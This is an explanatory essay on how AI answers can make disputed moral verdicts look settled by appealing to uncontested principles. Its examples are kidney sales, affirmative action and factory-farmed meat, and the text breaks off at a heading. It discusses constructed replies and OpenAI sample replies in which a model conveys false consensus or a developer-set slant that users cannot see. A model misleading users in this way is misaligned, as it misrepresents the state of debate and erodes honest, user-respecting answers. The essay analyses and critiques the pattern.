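# Disputed moral verdicts presented as settled by appeal to principles everyone accepts, in AI answers

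## Principle, application and the premise between them

Large language models, which power chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, routinely answer moral questions. Some of these questions have answers that hardly anyone disputes, while others divide informed people who reason in good faith. A model can blur this difference by citing a moral principle that everyone accepts and treating a disputed conclusion as though the principle settled it. "Laundering" is a convenient name for this fault.

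Here is a constructed example, not the output of any real model. A user asks whether it is wrong to buy a kidney from someone who needs the money, and the model replies:

> Yes. Exploiting people in poverty is wrong, and that isn't really a matter of opinion. When kidneys are for sale, people with money get organs from people who need cash. An ethical society cannot accept that, however carefully the sale is arranged.

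Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

- Principle (a general moral claim): it is wrong to exploit people in poverty.
- Bridging premise (the claim that connects the principle to the case): buying a kidney from someone who needs the money exploits that person.
- Verdict (the moral conclusion about the case): buying a kidney from someone who needs the money is wrong.

The reply never states the premise that connects the principle to the verdict, which is that paying for a kidney is exploitation. Its sentence about money and organs only describes the trade, in terms a defender of paid donation would accept. Opponents of kidney sales argue that a person with no good alternatives cannot refuse on fair terms, and that the buyer takes advantage of this. Defenders answer that nobody exploits a competent adult who understands the risks, agrees to the price and ends up better off, and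 that a ban removes an option from people who have few. The reply's application of the principle to kidney sales therefore depends on which side is right about exploitation.

### Why agreement on the principle stops short of the verdict

Suppose a reader is 99 per cent sure of the principle and 55 per cent sure of the bridging premise. The argument succeeds only if both are true, and the chance of that cannot exceed the chance of the less likely one, so here it lies between 54 and 55 per cent. Complete certainty about the principle would raise it only to 55 per cent. Separate arguments, such as one based on the medical risk to sellers, might make the verdict more probable, but the constructed reply does not include them.

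Surveys and legal history both suggest that people often agree on a principle but disagree about how it applies to particular cases. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) observed that people know murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, and that they believe in liberty but disagree about whether employers should have to provide health care. He calls such agreements "incompletely theorized" because people who accept the principle need not agree on what it entails. Legislators have made use of this vagueness when they could not settle how strict a safety rule should be. They agreed that regulation must be "feasible" or must leave "a margin of safety", and left the details to an agency. Such an agreement is real, but it cannot be good evidence about how the hard cases should be decided, because it was possible partly because it left them open.

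In *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, Prothro and Grigg (1960) compared agreement on abstract principles with agreement on specific applications among a sample of registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Between 94.7 and 98.0 per cent agreed with abstract statements such as "Every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy". The same people also responded to ten specific statements, on matters such as whether a Communist should be allowed to make a speech in the city. Agreement did not reach 90 per cent on any of the ten, and on more than half the respondents were closer to an even split than to unanimity. The two cities had unusually many highly educated voters, which the researchers expected to favour consensus.

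One of the ten concerned whether only taxpayers should vote in a city referendum on spending tax money. Prothro and Grigg reasoned that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, that people who pay no tax are citizens, and that they should therefore have the vote. Yet 75.8 per cent of the highly educated respondents in Ann Arbor, and 81.5 per cent in Tallahassee, took the opposite view. Presumably few of them doubted that non-taxpayers are citizens. More likely, they had agreed to a short statement of the principle while silently allowing for exceptions. In such a case the bridging premise has to include the claim that no exception applies, which is the part people dispute. Prothro and Grigg granted that good arguments could be made for the answers they had scored as undemocratic, which were "incorrect" only because they were inconsistent with the general statements.

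The survey is old and covers two college towns, but newer surveys show a similar pattern. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank that advocates free expression, commissioned surveys in 33 countries in October 2024. In most of those countries, people strongly supported free speech in the abstract, but support was lower and more divided for particular kinds of statement, such as insults to the national flag.

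Moral vocabulary is part of the explanation. In *Of the Standard of Taste*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume pointed out that some words carry praise or blame as part of their meaning. Anyone who speaks the language will condemn what the blaming words name, so agreement on the general precept is easy. In his example from heroic poetry, Homer and the French writer Fénelon both applaud prudence, but Homer's prudent Ulysses lies freely, while Fénelon's hero, the son of Ulysses, faces the gravest dangers rather than depart from the truth. Similarly, calling a purchase "exploitation" already condemns it, at least in the ordinary moral use of the word. "Exploitation is wrong" therefore adds very little, and the moral question is almost entirely what counts as exploitation.

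People can also agree on a verdict but not on the principles behind it, and Sunstein was mainly interested in such cases. For example, some people want to protect endangered species for the sake of nature itself, and others because an obscure plant may one day yield a medicine. Since neither kind of agreement guarantees the other, how far people agree on a verdict has to be checked separately.

### Three conditions

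An answer launders a verdict when all of the following hold:

1. The principle it cites is uncontested.
2. The bridging premise is contested.
3. The answer presents the verdict as settled and does not defend the bridging premise.

Take away any one of these and the fault is gone, though another may remain. The examples are again constructed.

The argument "Nobody should ever sell any part of the body, so selling a kidney is wrong" relies on a principle that many people reject. The speaker may be overconfident, but they state the disputed claim openly, so a reader who disagrees can see which claim to challenge.

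A firm tone is justified in the argument "Exploiting people in poverty is wrong, so it is wrong to take a destitute man's kidney after telling him he is having his appendix out." The argument uses the same principle as the original reply, but no informed person would dispute its bridging premise.

A model could write, "If buying a kidney from a poor person exploits him, which some ethicists hold and others deny, then it is wrong." This states both the principle and the contested premise without presenting the verdict as settled. The model could also argue at length that the sale is exploitation and firmly conclude that it is wrong. That answer might be one-sided, but the reader could still weigh the premise and the reasons given for it.

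A claim is contested when informed people who reason in good faith disagree about it. They may have all the relevant facts and be very confident on each side. Contested claims are easily confused with uncertain ones, which the evidence does not settle. For example, nobody knows exactly how many people would keep donating kidneys for free in a country that had just legalised payment, and both sides of the debate over payment can agree on that. More data on donation rates would reduce this uncertainty but might not resolve their disagreement about whether payment is exploitative.

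The number of people who reject a claim also does not settle whether a model should present two sides. The test is whether informed people dispute the claim in good faith. In the 1960 survey, 42.0 per cent of the Tallahassee respondents said that a Black citizen should not be allowed to run for mayor, but that does not by itself mean a model asked about it today should treat the question as open. Applying the test takes judgment about who is informed and what counts as good faith. People can disagree about that too, so some borderline cases will remain.

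A contested verdict can still be true. Buying kidneys from the poor may well be wrong, in which case the verdict in the constructed reply is correct. The reply is still at fault because it also conveys, mostly by its tone and by the remark that this is not a matter of opinion, that informed people no longer disagree. That is false whether or not the verdict is true. The reply also gives a reader who accepts the verdict on those terms no way to answer someone who denies that the sale is exploitation.

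People can leave out a premise without intending to deceive. An argument with an unstated premise is an enthymeme, and *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) treats enthymemes as a normal way to save words, since people tend not to say what their audience already accepts. Someone whose friends all regard kidney sales as exploitation may leave the premise out because it seems too obvious to mention. The same paper cites research on how political speakers use enthymemes to get contestable claims past scrutiny, and a suggestion by Reboul (2011) that readers who supply a missing premise themselves take it for their own and believe it more readily. Readers can't tell from the text alone whether an omission was innocent or strategic.

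### How a language model comes to give moral answers

Developers first train a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. That text includes all kinds of moral arguments, many of them presumably written for readers who already shared the author's premises. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, list the usual methods: having the model imitate example answers, training it on comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewarding it for the answers it produces. Written rules can guide the process. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says in its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 that it aimed post-training at the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution, and that paid workers help improve its models by choosing between answers.

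Training could make a contested premise look settled at several points. A worker comparing two answers may prefer the one that starts from a principle they share and reaches a verdict they like, without noticing that a step is missing. The mix of opinions in the training examples also matters. Liu and colleagues took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They trained models on mixtures in which the share of examples following one group ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of ten. On questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance. If 70 per cent of the examples followed one group, a model would typically side with that group more than 70 per cent of the time. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed much closer to the proportions in the data.

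Such a lean can be hard to remove. Liu and colleagues found that a second round of imitation, on a balanced set of examples, brought a slanted model back to roughly equal agreement with both groups, but training on balanced comparisons changed it little. Similarly, *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that the example answers largely fixed a model's stances and that later training on a standard set of comparisons had little effect on them. The main experiments by Liu and colleagues used small models and multiple-choice questions, so they show how one opinion can displace another but do not show a model arguing badly from a principle.

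Rewarding models for better arguments does not obviously help, because a well-built argument can still start from an unexamined premise. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that a model rewarded for the quality of its moral arguments committed to verdicts more readily and held to them more stably. But the model also accepted the user's framing more often and became worse at matching fables to their morals, one of the tests of its moral judgment. Research by Dillion and colleagues (2025), cited in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), suggests that people rate models' moral advice as highly as that of professional ethicists, or higher, so the effect on readers could be considerable. No published study appears to measure how often AI answers use widely accepted principles to present disputed verdicts as settled.

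### Four ways the premise disappears

A word may change meaning between the principle and the verdict, as "discrimination" can in arguments about affirmative action. This is called equivocation. The premise linking the principle to the verdict may go unstated, as when someone moves from the wrongness of cruelty straight to the wrongness of eating meat. Someone may also overlook a competing consideration and treat a pro tanto principle as absolute, although such a principle always counts for or against an act but can be outweighed by other considerations. Or someone may make a sweeping claim, for example about hate speech laws, and defend only a weaker one when challenged, which philosophers call motte and bailey.

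## Affirmative action and the principle that discrimination is wrong

Affirmative action loosely refers to measures that aim to improve the prospects of groups that employers and universities once shut out, such as Black Americans. Some only widen the search for candidates, for example by advertising a job in more places. Others count race in an applicant's favour in university admissions, and most of the controversy is about those.

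OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes an example in which a user asks a model whether it believes in affirmative action. OpenAI generally wants its models to take no side on disputed moral questions, and the example gives two acceptable replies. In one, the model says it has no opinion and offers to present various perspectives. In the other, it sets out both sides. Supporters see the policy as a way to equalise opportunity for groups that historical inequalities have held back, while critics see favouring people for their group identity as a form of discrimination.

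Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can replace this default. If a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, OpenAI accepts a reply that calls the policy "inherently contradictory" for fighting racial discrimination by discriminating on the basis of race. The sample reply breaks off soon after, and a full answer might go on to defend the claim. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It generally permits such customisation anyway, though it warns that some forms of intentional deception break its usage policies.

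These examples come from the version of 27 October 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026, and its summaries of those updates do not mention affirmative action. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the document, so the examples show which answers OpenAI would accept but are weak evidence of how often ChatGPT gives them.

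Arguing one side on request is fine, but the phrase "inherently contradictory" makes a disputed moral verdict sound like a point of logic. A user who hasn't seen the developer's instruction could easily mistake it for one.

### Two senses of "discrimination"

Written out, the moral argument behind the sample reply has the same shape as the one about kidneys:

- Principle: racial discrimination is wrong.
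- Bridging premise: affirmative action is racial discrimination.
- Verdict: affirmative action is wrong.

Most people would accept the principle at once. The bridging premise can look like a plain description, but "discrimination" has at least two meanings. It can mean differential treatment, which is treating people differently because of their group. An observer could record this without taking a moral view. It can also mean wrongful disadvantage, which is making people worse off because of their group in a way that wrongs them. This second meaning includes a moral judgment, as "exploitation" does.

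| Meaning of "racial discrimination" | "Racial discrimination is wrong" | "Affirmative action is racial discrimination" |
|---|---|---|
| Differential treatment | Contested | True of admissions policies that count race |
| Wrongful disadvantage | True by definition | Contested |

If "discrimination" means differential treatment throughout the argument, the premise that affirmative action is discrimination is clearly true of a university that counts an applicant's race, though not of one that only advertises in more schools. But the principle that discrimination is wrong then implies that every practice that treats people differently by race is wrong. That includes a film director considering only Black actors for the part of Martin Luther King, and a clinic offering sickle cell tests first to the groups most likely to carry the gene. Some people believe that race should never, or almost never,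 affect how an institution treats someone, but many informed people disagree, so not everyone accepts the principle in this sense.

If "discrimination" means wrongful disadvantage, the principle that discrimination is wrong is true by definition. Applying it to affirmative action then requires the premise that affirmative action wrongs the applicants who lose places because of it. The two sides disagree about that premise, so anyone who asserts it without argument is assuming the verdict.

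No single meaning of "racial discrimination" makes both premises uncontested. The argument looks strong because a reader can take the term one way in the principle and another way in the bridging premise, accepting the easier reading each time. This is equivocation. The term is all that connects affirmative action to wrongness, so the argument is valid only if its meaning stays fixed. If the meaning changes, the argument has four terms instead of three, and the conclusion doesn't follow. The same mistake is easier to see in the argument that nothing light is dark, feathers are light, and so no feather is dark.

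The charge of contradiction relies on the same shift in the meaning of "discrimination". Supporters accept differential treatment as a means of reducing wrongful disadvantage, which may be unfair or unwise but isn't contradictory. Even if the word kept a single meaning, the policy would not contradict itself, just as foresters don't contradict themselves when they light small fires to prevent large ones. An opponent could argue more plausibly that affirmative action defeats its own purpose, because counting race in admissions keeps people thinking in racial terms. That objection is serious, but it needs evidence because it is partly a claim about how people respond to such policies.

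Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI uses "discriminate" to mean differential treatment. Under a rule that neither developers nor users can override, a model that helps someone make a decision should not discriminate or show preference based on protected traits "unless legally or contextually required", as with age restrictions on a service. The exception makes sense only if "discriminate" can refer to treatment that is sometimes acceptable, because nobody would write an exception to allow wrongful disadvantage.

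The default answer that gives both sides avoids presenting a disputed verdict as settled, because it attributes the word "discrimination" to critics. But it does not explain that the two sides disagree about whether the policy's differential treatment is wrong. A supporter could agree that the policy is "a form of discrimination" if that only means differential treatment.

### The same mistake with "equality"

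Supporters of affirmative action can equivocate too. Here is another constructed reply, this time to the question whether universities should practise it:

> Yes. Racial equality is a basic value, and no decent society treats it as optional. Some groups still reach university far less often than others, and affirmative action is how universities correct that.

The argument runs:

- Principle: universities should do what racial equality requires.
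- Bridging premise: racial equality requires affirmative action.
- Verdict: universities should practise affirmative action.

"Racial equality" can mean that a university applies the same criteria to every applicant, whatever their race. The bridging premise then fails, at least for policies that count race, since they apply different criteria. The phrase can also mean that people of every race have similar prospects of getting in. That makes the bridging premise more plausible, though someone would still have to show that other measures, such as extra help for poorer applicants, could not do as well. But the principle then requires universities to even out the prospects of racial groups, if necessary by counting race, and many people who sincerely believe in racial equality reject that. The reply draws on easy agreement that nobody should lose out because of their race, but uses it to support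 a claim about the prospects of groups.

A more exact definition of equality helps less than one might hope. According to an old formula, justice means treating like cases alike. OpenAI's fairness rule contains a version of this formula, under which the model should ignore irrelevant details and apply "the same reasoning and standards across similar situations". In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to score two identical proofs of Pythagoras' theorem, one by Mike and one by Maria. Both should get a 5, and giving Maria 4.5 breaks the rule. A student's name doesn't affect whether a proof works, so nobody needs to argue about whether the cases are alike.

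Supporters and opponents of affirmative action in admissions can both honestly claim to treat like cases alike, because they disagree mostly about which applicants are alike. Suppose two applicants, one Black and one white, have the same grades. An opponent thinks they are alike in everything that matters. A supporter might think they differ, because one earned those grades despite obstacles the other didn't face, or because a university with few Black students has more to gain from admitting another.

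Some legal theorists have concluded that equality is an empty idea, because the formula gives no guidance until people decide which differences matter and adds nothing once they have. This seems too strong. Under the formula, anyone who treats two people differently must name a difference between them and stand by it in other cases, which is enough to rule out the 4.5. The belief that people matter equally, whatever their race, is also enough to condemn slavery and segregation without much further theory. But a university can't determine from either the formula or this belief whether an applicant's race is a relevant difference.

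### The dispute in American law

American judges have argued over these meanings at length. In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that the admissions systems at Harvard and the University of North Carolina violated the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws". Chief Justice Roberts (2023) wrote for the majority, "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it."

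Taken alone, that sentence has the same weakness as OpenAI's sample reply. It is a truism if "discrimination" means wrongful disadvantage, but a contested claim if it means any differential treatment. The earlier rulings that Roberts quotes do not make clear which he means. In the extract printed in *American Constitutionalism*, he cites one ruling that describes the clause's core purpose as ending "all governmentally imposed discrimination based on race", and then another that refers to "invidious racial discrimination". "Invidious" means unjust or hateful, and a judge has little reason to add the word unless some discrimination is not invidious.

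But Roberts did not rely on the word "discrimination", because he also stated the bridging premise outright. He endorsed the plaintiffs' argument in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case that ended legal segregation in public schools, that no state may "use race as a factor in affording educational opportunities", and he supported it with a line of precedents. The legal test the majority applied also allows a racial classification when the government has a strong enough reason, so the majority did not condemn all differential treatment.

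Justice Sotomayor (2023), joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, dissented in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*. She starts from the same clause and also relies on *Brown*. In her view the clause guarantees racial equality, and institutions may use race-conscious means to achieve it in a society that "is not, and has never been, colorblind".

Much of her evidence is historical. People already disagreed about what counts as discrimination when Congress passed the Fourteenth Amendment. That Congress rejected wording that would have barred states from recognising any distinction of race or colour. It also expanded the Freedmen's Bureau, which was then educating about 100,000 students a year, nearly all of them Black. President Andrew Johnson vetoed the bill on the grounds that it benefited a particular class of citizens, and Congress overrode him.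 He also vetoed the Civil Rights Act of 1866, partly because he thought it gave "discriminating protection to colored persons", and Congress overrode him again.

Roberts's position is close to what legal scholars call anticlassification, the view that discrimination is wrong because it sorts people by race at all, while Sotomayor's is close to antisubordination, the view that it is wrong because it keeps a racial group in an inferior position. Segregation did both, which helps explain why each side can cite *Brown*. Each can also cite Justice Harlan's dissent in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), in which the Court upheld segregated railway carriages. Harlan wrote that the Constitution is colour-blind and also objected that the law perpetuated a caste system.

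The two views disagree about a policy that sorts people by race to raise a group's position, and about one that does no sorting but leaves the group where it was. Sotomayor discusses *Green v. School Board of New Kent County* (1968), which concerned a school board that let pupils choose their school regardless of race. Some 85 per cent of the Black children still attended an all-Black school. The Court told the board to take whatever steps might be necessary for a system in which "racial discrimination would be eliminated root and branch". That wording is very close to Roberts's sentence about eliminating all racial discrimination, but in 2023 the Court stopped universities from going beyond a race-blind rule, which it had required officials to do in 1968.

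Academics also disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action* recounts that when federal rules on the subject looked likely to affect hiring on American campuses, some professors argued vehemently against them and others for them. Given that history and the split in the Court, affirmative action is contested in the sense that matters for laundering. A model can still give a firm answer about the law. Since 2023, American universities in general may not favour an applicant because of race as such. But a court ruling cannot settle whether doing so is morally wrong.

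### Redefinitions and untypical cases

Speakers sometimes deal with the ambiguity by announcing a definition. One person says that real discrimination is any use of race. Another says that it is prejudice backed by power, so a policy favouring a weaker group can't be discrimination. Philosophers call this a persuasive definition. The speaker changes what a word applies to but keeps its emotional force, so the audience's disapproval moves to a new target or away from an old one. The words "real" and "true" are often signs of it, as in "true equality". Unlike equivocation, a persuasive definition can keep the word's meaning the same throughout the argument, and the argument may be valid. But speakers usually give no reason to think that everything under the new definition deserves the old disapproval.

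The choice of label can have a similar effect. In 1996 Californians voted on Proposition 209, a measure to end racial preferences in the state's public universities, jobs and contracts. One official description given to voters presented it as an attempt to eliminate "affirmative action". Another, by the Attorney General, presented it as a limit on "discrimination and preferential treatment" and did not use the phrase "affirmative action". The proposition itself forbade the state both to discriminate and to grant preferential treatment, so it did not depend on anyone agreeing that a preference is discrimination.

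In 2012 the blogger Scott Alexander described a related mistake, which he called the noncentral fallacy and also "the worst argument in the world". *The Central Fallacy* summarises it as criticising a marginal member of a category for features of the category that the member may not have. The word "criminal" brings to mind someone like Al Capone. Martin Luther King also broke the law, but he had almost none of the qualities that people condemn in Capone.

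"Racial discrimination" similarly brings to mind segregated schools, or a landlord who refuses Black tenants. These cases involve contempt for a group and help keep it disadvantaged. Affirmative action resembles them in one respect: race affects who gets what. A reader who agrees that racial discrimination is wrong while picturing the landlord has not yet agreed to anything about affirmative action. The argument may therefore mislead without equivocating, even if "discrimination" means differential treatment throughout.

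Pointing this out does not show that affirmative action is acceptable. In a reply to Alexander, *Defending the Non-Central Fallacy* says that fitting the pattern is not enough to discredit an argument. The critic also has to show that the argument stops being convincing once it is laid out that way. An opponent of affirmative action can answer that the landlord's conduct was wrong because someone lost out over their race, and that the university's conduct shares exactly this feature. The two sides are then back to disagreeing, but now openly, about what makes discrimination wrong.

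For the same reason, an answer that describes the pattern is better than one that names it. One commenter in *Revisiting Non-centrality* observes that calling an argument a fallacy ends the conversation. Asking whether the university shows contempt, as the landlord does, and whether contempt is what matters gives the user something to think about.

Supporters of affirmative action can also rely on the condemnation people already feel for typical cases of discrimination. Sotomayor points out that opponents of school integration in the 1960s used colour-blind arguments much like the majority's. A careless reader could extend their disapproval of those opponents to anyone who opposes affirmative action now. Sotomayor's own argument does not depend on this, because her main point is that the Court considered and rejected the colour-blind reading of *Brown* in 1968.

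### If one sense is the correct one

An opponent of affirmative action might say that by "discrimination" they always mean differential treatment, and that differential treatment by race is wrong. In that case they are not equivocating, their argument is valid, and they may be right. The fact that people use the word in two senses doesn't show that both describe something wrong, or which one matters morally. A supporter can reply, just as consistently, that what makes discrimination wrong has always been the subordination of one group to another.

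Each of them then has to defend the claim that the other disputes. The opponent needs to explain why differential treatment is wrong even when its purpose is to help a group that law and custom held down. They might argue that a university owes each applicant a judgment on their own merits, or that the policy burdens rejected applicants for wrongs they did not commit. They might also doubt that we can trust officials to tell helpful racial distinctions from harmful ones. And they should say whether the film director and the clinic are exceptions and, if so, why the university isn't one too.

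A supporter of affirmative action needs to explain why an applicant who would have been admitted if not for their race has no complaint, or has one that other considerations outweigh. They might argue that nobody is entitled to a place under any particular set of criteria, and that such a rejection does not treat the applicant as inferior. That is harder to say to someone whose own group has suffered discrimination. This problem arose in the Harvard case, where the plaintiffs alleged that the university had treated Asian American applicants unfairly.

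None of this has to make an answer long or timid. A developer who wants an opponent's voice could get this constructed reply:

> No. A university shouldn't treat applicants differently because of their race, even to help a group that has suffered from racism. It has a duty to judge each of them as an individual.

This is as firm as calling the policy contradictory, and a supporter who reads it knows which claim to answer.

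## Eating meat and the principle that cruelty is wrong

An argument can keep the meaning of every word fixed and still leave out the claims that matter most. In this constructed reply, a user has asked whether it is wrong to buy factory-farmed meat:

> Yes. Cruelty to animals is wrong, so buying factory-farmed meat is wrong. Many people would rather not hear that, but there is no serious case on the other side.

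"Cruelty" can slide between describing an act and condemning it, much as "discrimination" can. Suppose, though, that it means the same thing throughout: causing severe suffering without a good enough reason. The verdict still doesn't follow, because the principle is about causing suffering and the verdict is about shopping. To get from one to the other, the reply needs several hidden, or unstated, premises:

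- Animals on factory farms suffer severely.
- Their suffering matters enough to count against what people gain from it.
- Taste, price and custom do not justify causing it.
- A person who buys the meat shares responsibility for it.

Each of these is plausible, but someone who is 80 per cent sure of each and thinks they are independent should be only about 41 per cent sure that all four are true.

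### Where people disagree

How badly farm animals suffer is largely a question of fact. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola et al., 2025) reports that farmers typically confine animals in overcrowded conditions, and that people slaughter more than 70 billion animals a year (not counting fish), often without stunning them. The industry's defenders respond that standard practices are humane. Better evidence about conditions on farms could do a lot to resolve that disagreement.

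Evidence about farms cannot show how much the animals' suffering matters morally. Contractualists hold that morality consists of the rules that rational agents would agree to live by. Because animals cannot take part in such an agreement, the philosopher Peter Carruthers concludes that they have no moral standing of their own. He can still condemn a man for tormenting a cat, because doing so shows a cruel character. But this reason for accepting that cruelty is wrong gives little support to the verdict that eating meat is wrong, since someone who buys chicken need not be cruel.

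Other people think animal suffering counts, but counts for less because animals are less intelligent. In a reply on Econlib (2016), the philosopher Michael Huemer doubted that intelligence makes any difference to how bad torture is. Even if torturing a clever person were ten times worse than torturing a dim one, he argued, the meat industry kills so many animals that it would still be the worst problem in the world. A defender of his view could add that if there is a 1 per cent chance that a farm animal's suffering matters 1 per cent as much as a person's, then the suffering of 70 billion animals has the same expected weight as the suffering of 7 million people. This arithmetic should trouble anyone who gives animals a little weight or is unsure whether to, but a committed contractualist gives them none and may also object to adding up harms in this way.

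In a passage reprinted in *Robert Nozick (1938-2002) on the Moral Status of Animals* (2004), Robert Nozick supposed that Americans could eat just as healthily and cheaply without meat, and asked whether the extra pleasure of eating it outweighs animals' lives and pain. The question is harder where his supposition is false, as it is for a herding family with little else to eat. People for whom a dish is part of their religion or family history may also say that they would lose more than the pleasure of its taste. Some common defences of eating meat are weaker. The textbook chapter *Eating Animals is Immoral* argues against three: that it is natural, that it is necessary, and that people have always done it.

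### Whether one purchase makes a difference

Even the claim that buyers share responsibility can be disputed. Farms raise animals only because people pay for them, but shops order chickens in bulk, so no farmer finds out when one customer buys lentils instead.

The usual answer is to calculate an expected effect, which is the size of a possible effect multiplied by its probability. Suppose a supermarket chain changes its order only in blocks of 1,000 chickens. Most customers who give up a chicken don't affect the order, but one in every 1,000 causes the chain to order 1,000 fewer, and farms then raise 1,000 fewer birds. A customer who doesn't know how close the next threshold is should therefore expect to spare 1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1 chicken. The result is the same for any block size because the size cancels out.

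Philosophers including Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan have made influential arguments of this kind, which *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* sets out to refute. The weak point is the probability that one purchase changes how much a shop orders. Shops throw away unsold meat, so small changes in demand may not change their orders. Suppose the chain usually sells about 10,500 chickens a week, give or take 100, and changes its order only if sales fall below 10,000 or rise above 11,000. A customer who knows this knows that one chicken will almost certainly not change the order.

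The table uses invented numbers to show how much depends on that probability. The block is still 1,000 birds, and the customer gives up one chicken a week for 50 years, or 2,600 in all.

| Chance that one chicken tips the order | Expected chickens spared per chicken given up | Expected chickens spared over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 2,600 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.05 | 130 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 | 0.26 |

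Even at 1 in 20,000, a lifetime without chicken spares 130 birds, which seems worth some trouble, but at 1 in 10 million it is hard to see why the animals' welfare should give one customer a reason to abstain. In *Is It Wrong to Eat Meat from Factory Farms?*, Budolfson (2015) argues that the facts about supply chains undermine both utilitarian arguments like Singer's and animal rights arguments like Tom Regan's, and he calls both "too quick". According to the inefficacy objection as he presents it, Singer's premises even imply that eating meat has a positive expected effect on welfare, because the customer's pleasure is certain and the harm is so unlikely. Someone can accept all this and still think factory farming is an outrage.

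Defenders of the expected-effect argument reply that customers rarely know where the thresholds are. They add that if a million people gave up chicken, the industry would shrink, so the average effect per person cannot be tiny. Budolfson's side can answer that this average is a poor guide for one person who has reason to think that the order is nowhere near a threshold. When some people stop buying chicken, its price also falls and others buy more, so the average effect is probably below one bird. *Underappreciated consequentialist reasons to avoid consuming animal products* quotes Brian Tomasik, who still puts it at roughly one. Informed people disagree partly about economics, which a one-line answer about cruelty doesn't mention.

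### Choosing a premise on someone else's behalf

The constructed reply's claim that a buyer "shares responsibility" is deliberately vague about the kind of responsibility. Anyone assessing the reply has to specify the kind. A common rule is to add the weakest premise (the one that claims least) that makes the argument valid.

Taken literally, the rule is too easy to satisfy. The premise "if cruelty to animals is wrong, then buying factory-farmed meat is wrong" makes the argument valid, but it only restates that the verdict follows, without giving a reason. A premise of the same form would make a valid argument from "grass is green" to "selling kidneys is wrong." So the premise also has to show how the principle is relevant to the verdict.

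A practical way to find the missing premise is to look for what the conclusion mentions but the stated premise doesn't, which here is buying. The premise might be "it is wrong to buy anything from anyone who is cruel to animals", but that is stronger than the argument needs, since it forbids buying bread from a baker who kicks his dog. "It is wrong to buy a product if making it involves cruelty to animals" claims less but may still rule out some medicines. Weakening a premise often means the argument needs another one, and here adding "when the buyer could easily do without it" allows for the medicines but requires the further claim that people could easily do without meat.

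Several different premises can remain after this process. Buying meat might be wrong because it causes more cruelty, and Budolfson's objection threatens this premise most directly. It might also be wrong because it makes the buyer complicit, whatever its effects. The Prindle Institute's *Why It's OK To Buy that Steak* holds that a strong case for changing society's diet does not show that one person's steak is wrong, and an essay on the same site replies that complicity is enough to make it wrong. Perrine, in *Consequentialism, Animal Ethics, and the Value of Valuing*, proposes another premise, that people who know where their meat comes from and keep eating it do not disapprove of its origins as strongly as they should. None of these premises implies another, so the rule cannot identify one as the weakest.

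The choice of premise can be unfair to the speaker. A critic could supply "killing an animal for food is always cruel" and refute it with the example of a well-kept hen killed painlessly, although the reply mentioned only factory farms. The choice can also be too generous, as when a sympathetic reader supplies Perrine's premise and credits a two-sentence answer with an argument it never contained. A reader can ask a person which premise they meant. A model will also answer that question, but it may be composing a reason for the first time. Software that reconstructs arguments has to make the same choice. It is often fairest to list the plausible premises and say what would count against each.

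### Two philosophers who show their working

Mylan Engel and Alastair Norcross both reach roughly the verdict in the constructed reply, and both explain how they get there.

Engel's *The Immorality of Eating Meat* (2000) argues from beliefs that Engel thinks his readers already hold, such as that, other things being equal, a world with less pain is better. It does not assume that animals are equal to humans or have a right to life. Engel numbers the beliefs so that a reader who rejects the conclusion can say which one they reject. He also considers the objection that someone might simply give one up. Engel (2016) defends the limited verdict that eating animals is wrong when equally nutritious plant foods are available.

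The later article starts from principles that Engel says "we all accept", just as a laundered argument does, but he then argues that they apply to eating meat, a step missing from the constructed reply. Still, showing that someone's beliefs conflict with eating meat does not show whether they should change their beliefs or their diet. An essay from the Prindle Institute makes this point by noting that if eating a dog is morally no different from eating a cow, a consistent person can conclude that both are wrong or that both are fine.

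In *Puppies, pigs, and people*, Norcross (2004) imagines a man called Fred who has lost the ability to enjoy chocolate, which he can restore with a hormone produced in the brains of tortured puppies. The police find 26 puppies in small wire cages in his basement, where he keeps each one for 26 weeks and then butchers it. Norcross argues that people who buy factory-farmed meat are in the same moral position as Fred, and he rejects several attempts to show that Fred is worse.

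Norcross also answers people who think humans matter more because they are rational. Some humans, such as babies, are no more rational than many animals, yet hardly anyone thinks it acceptable to farm these humans. Philosophers call this the argument from marginal cases. Norcross puts more weight on the reply that rationality may determine who can act wrongly, but that this does not make it relevant to who can be wronged.

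The comparison with Fred is specific enough for opponents to dispute particular parts of it. Budolfson can say that Fred's puppies suffer because of Fred, while the chickens would suffer whether or not one customer bought any. A contractualist can say that Fred's conduct reveals a cruelty that ordinary shopping does not. Abbate, in *Meat Eating and Responsibility*, accepts that the customer does wrong but denies that the customer is as bad as Fred, because social pressure and ingrained habit partly excuse the customer but not Fred.

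### What people say about animals and what they buy

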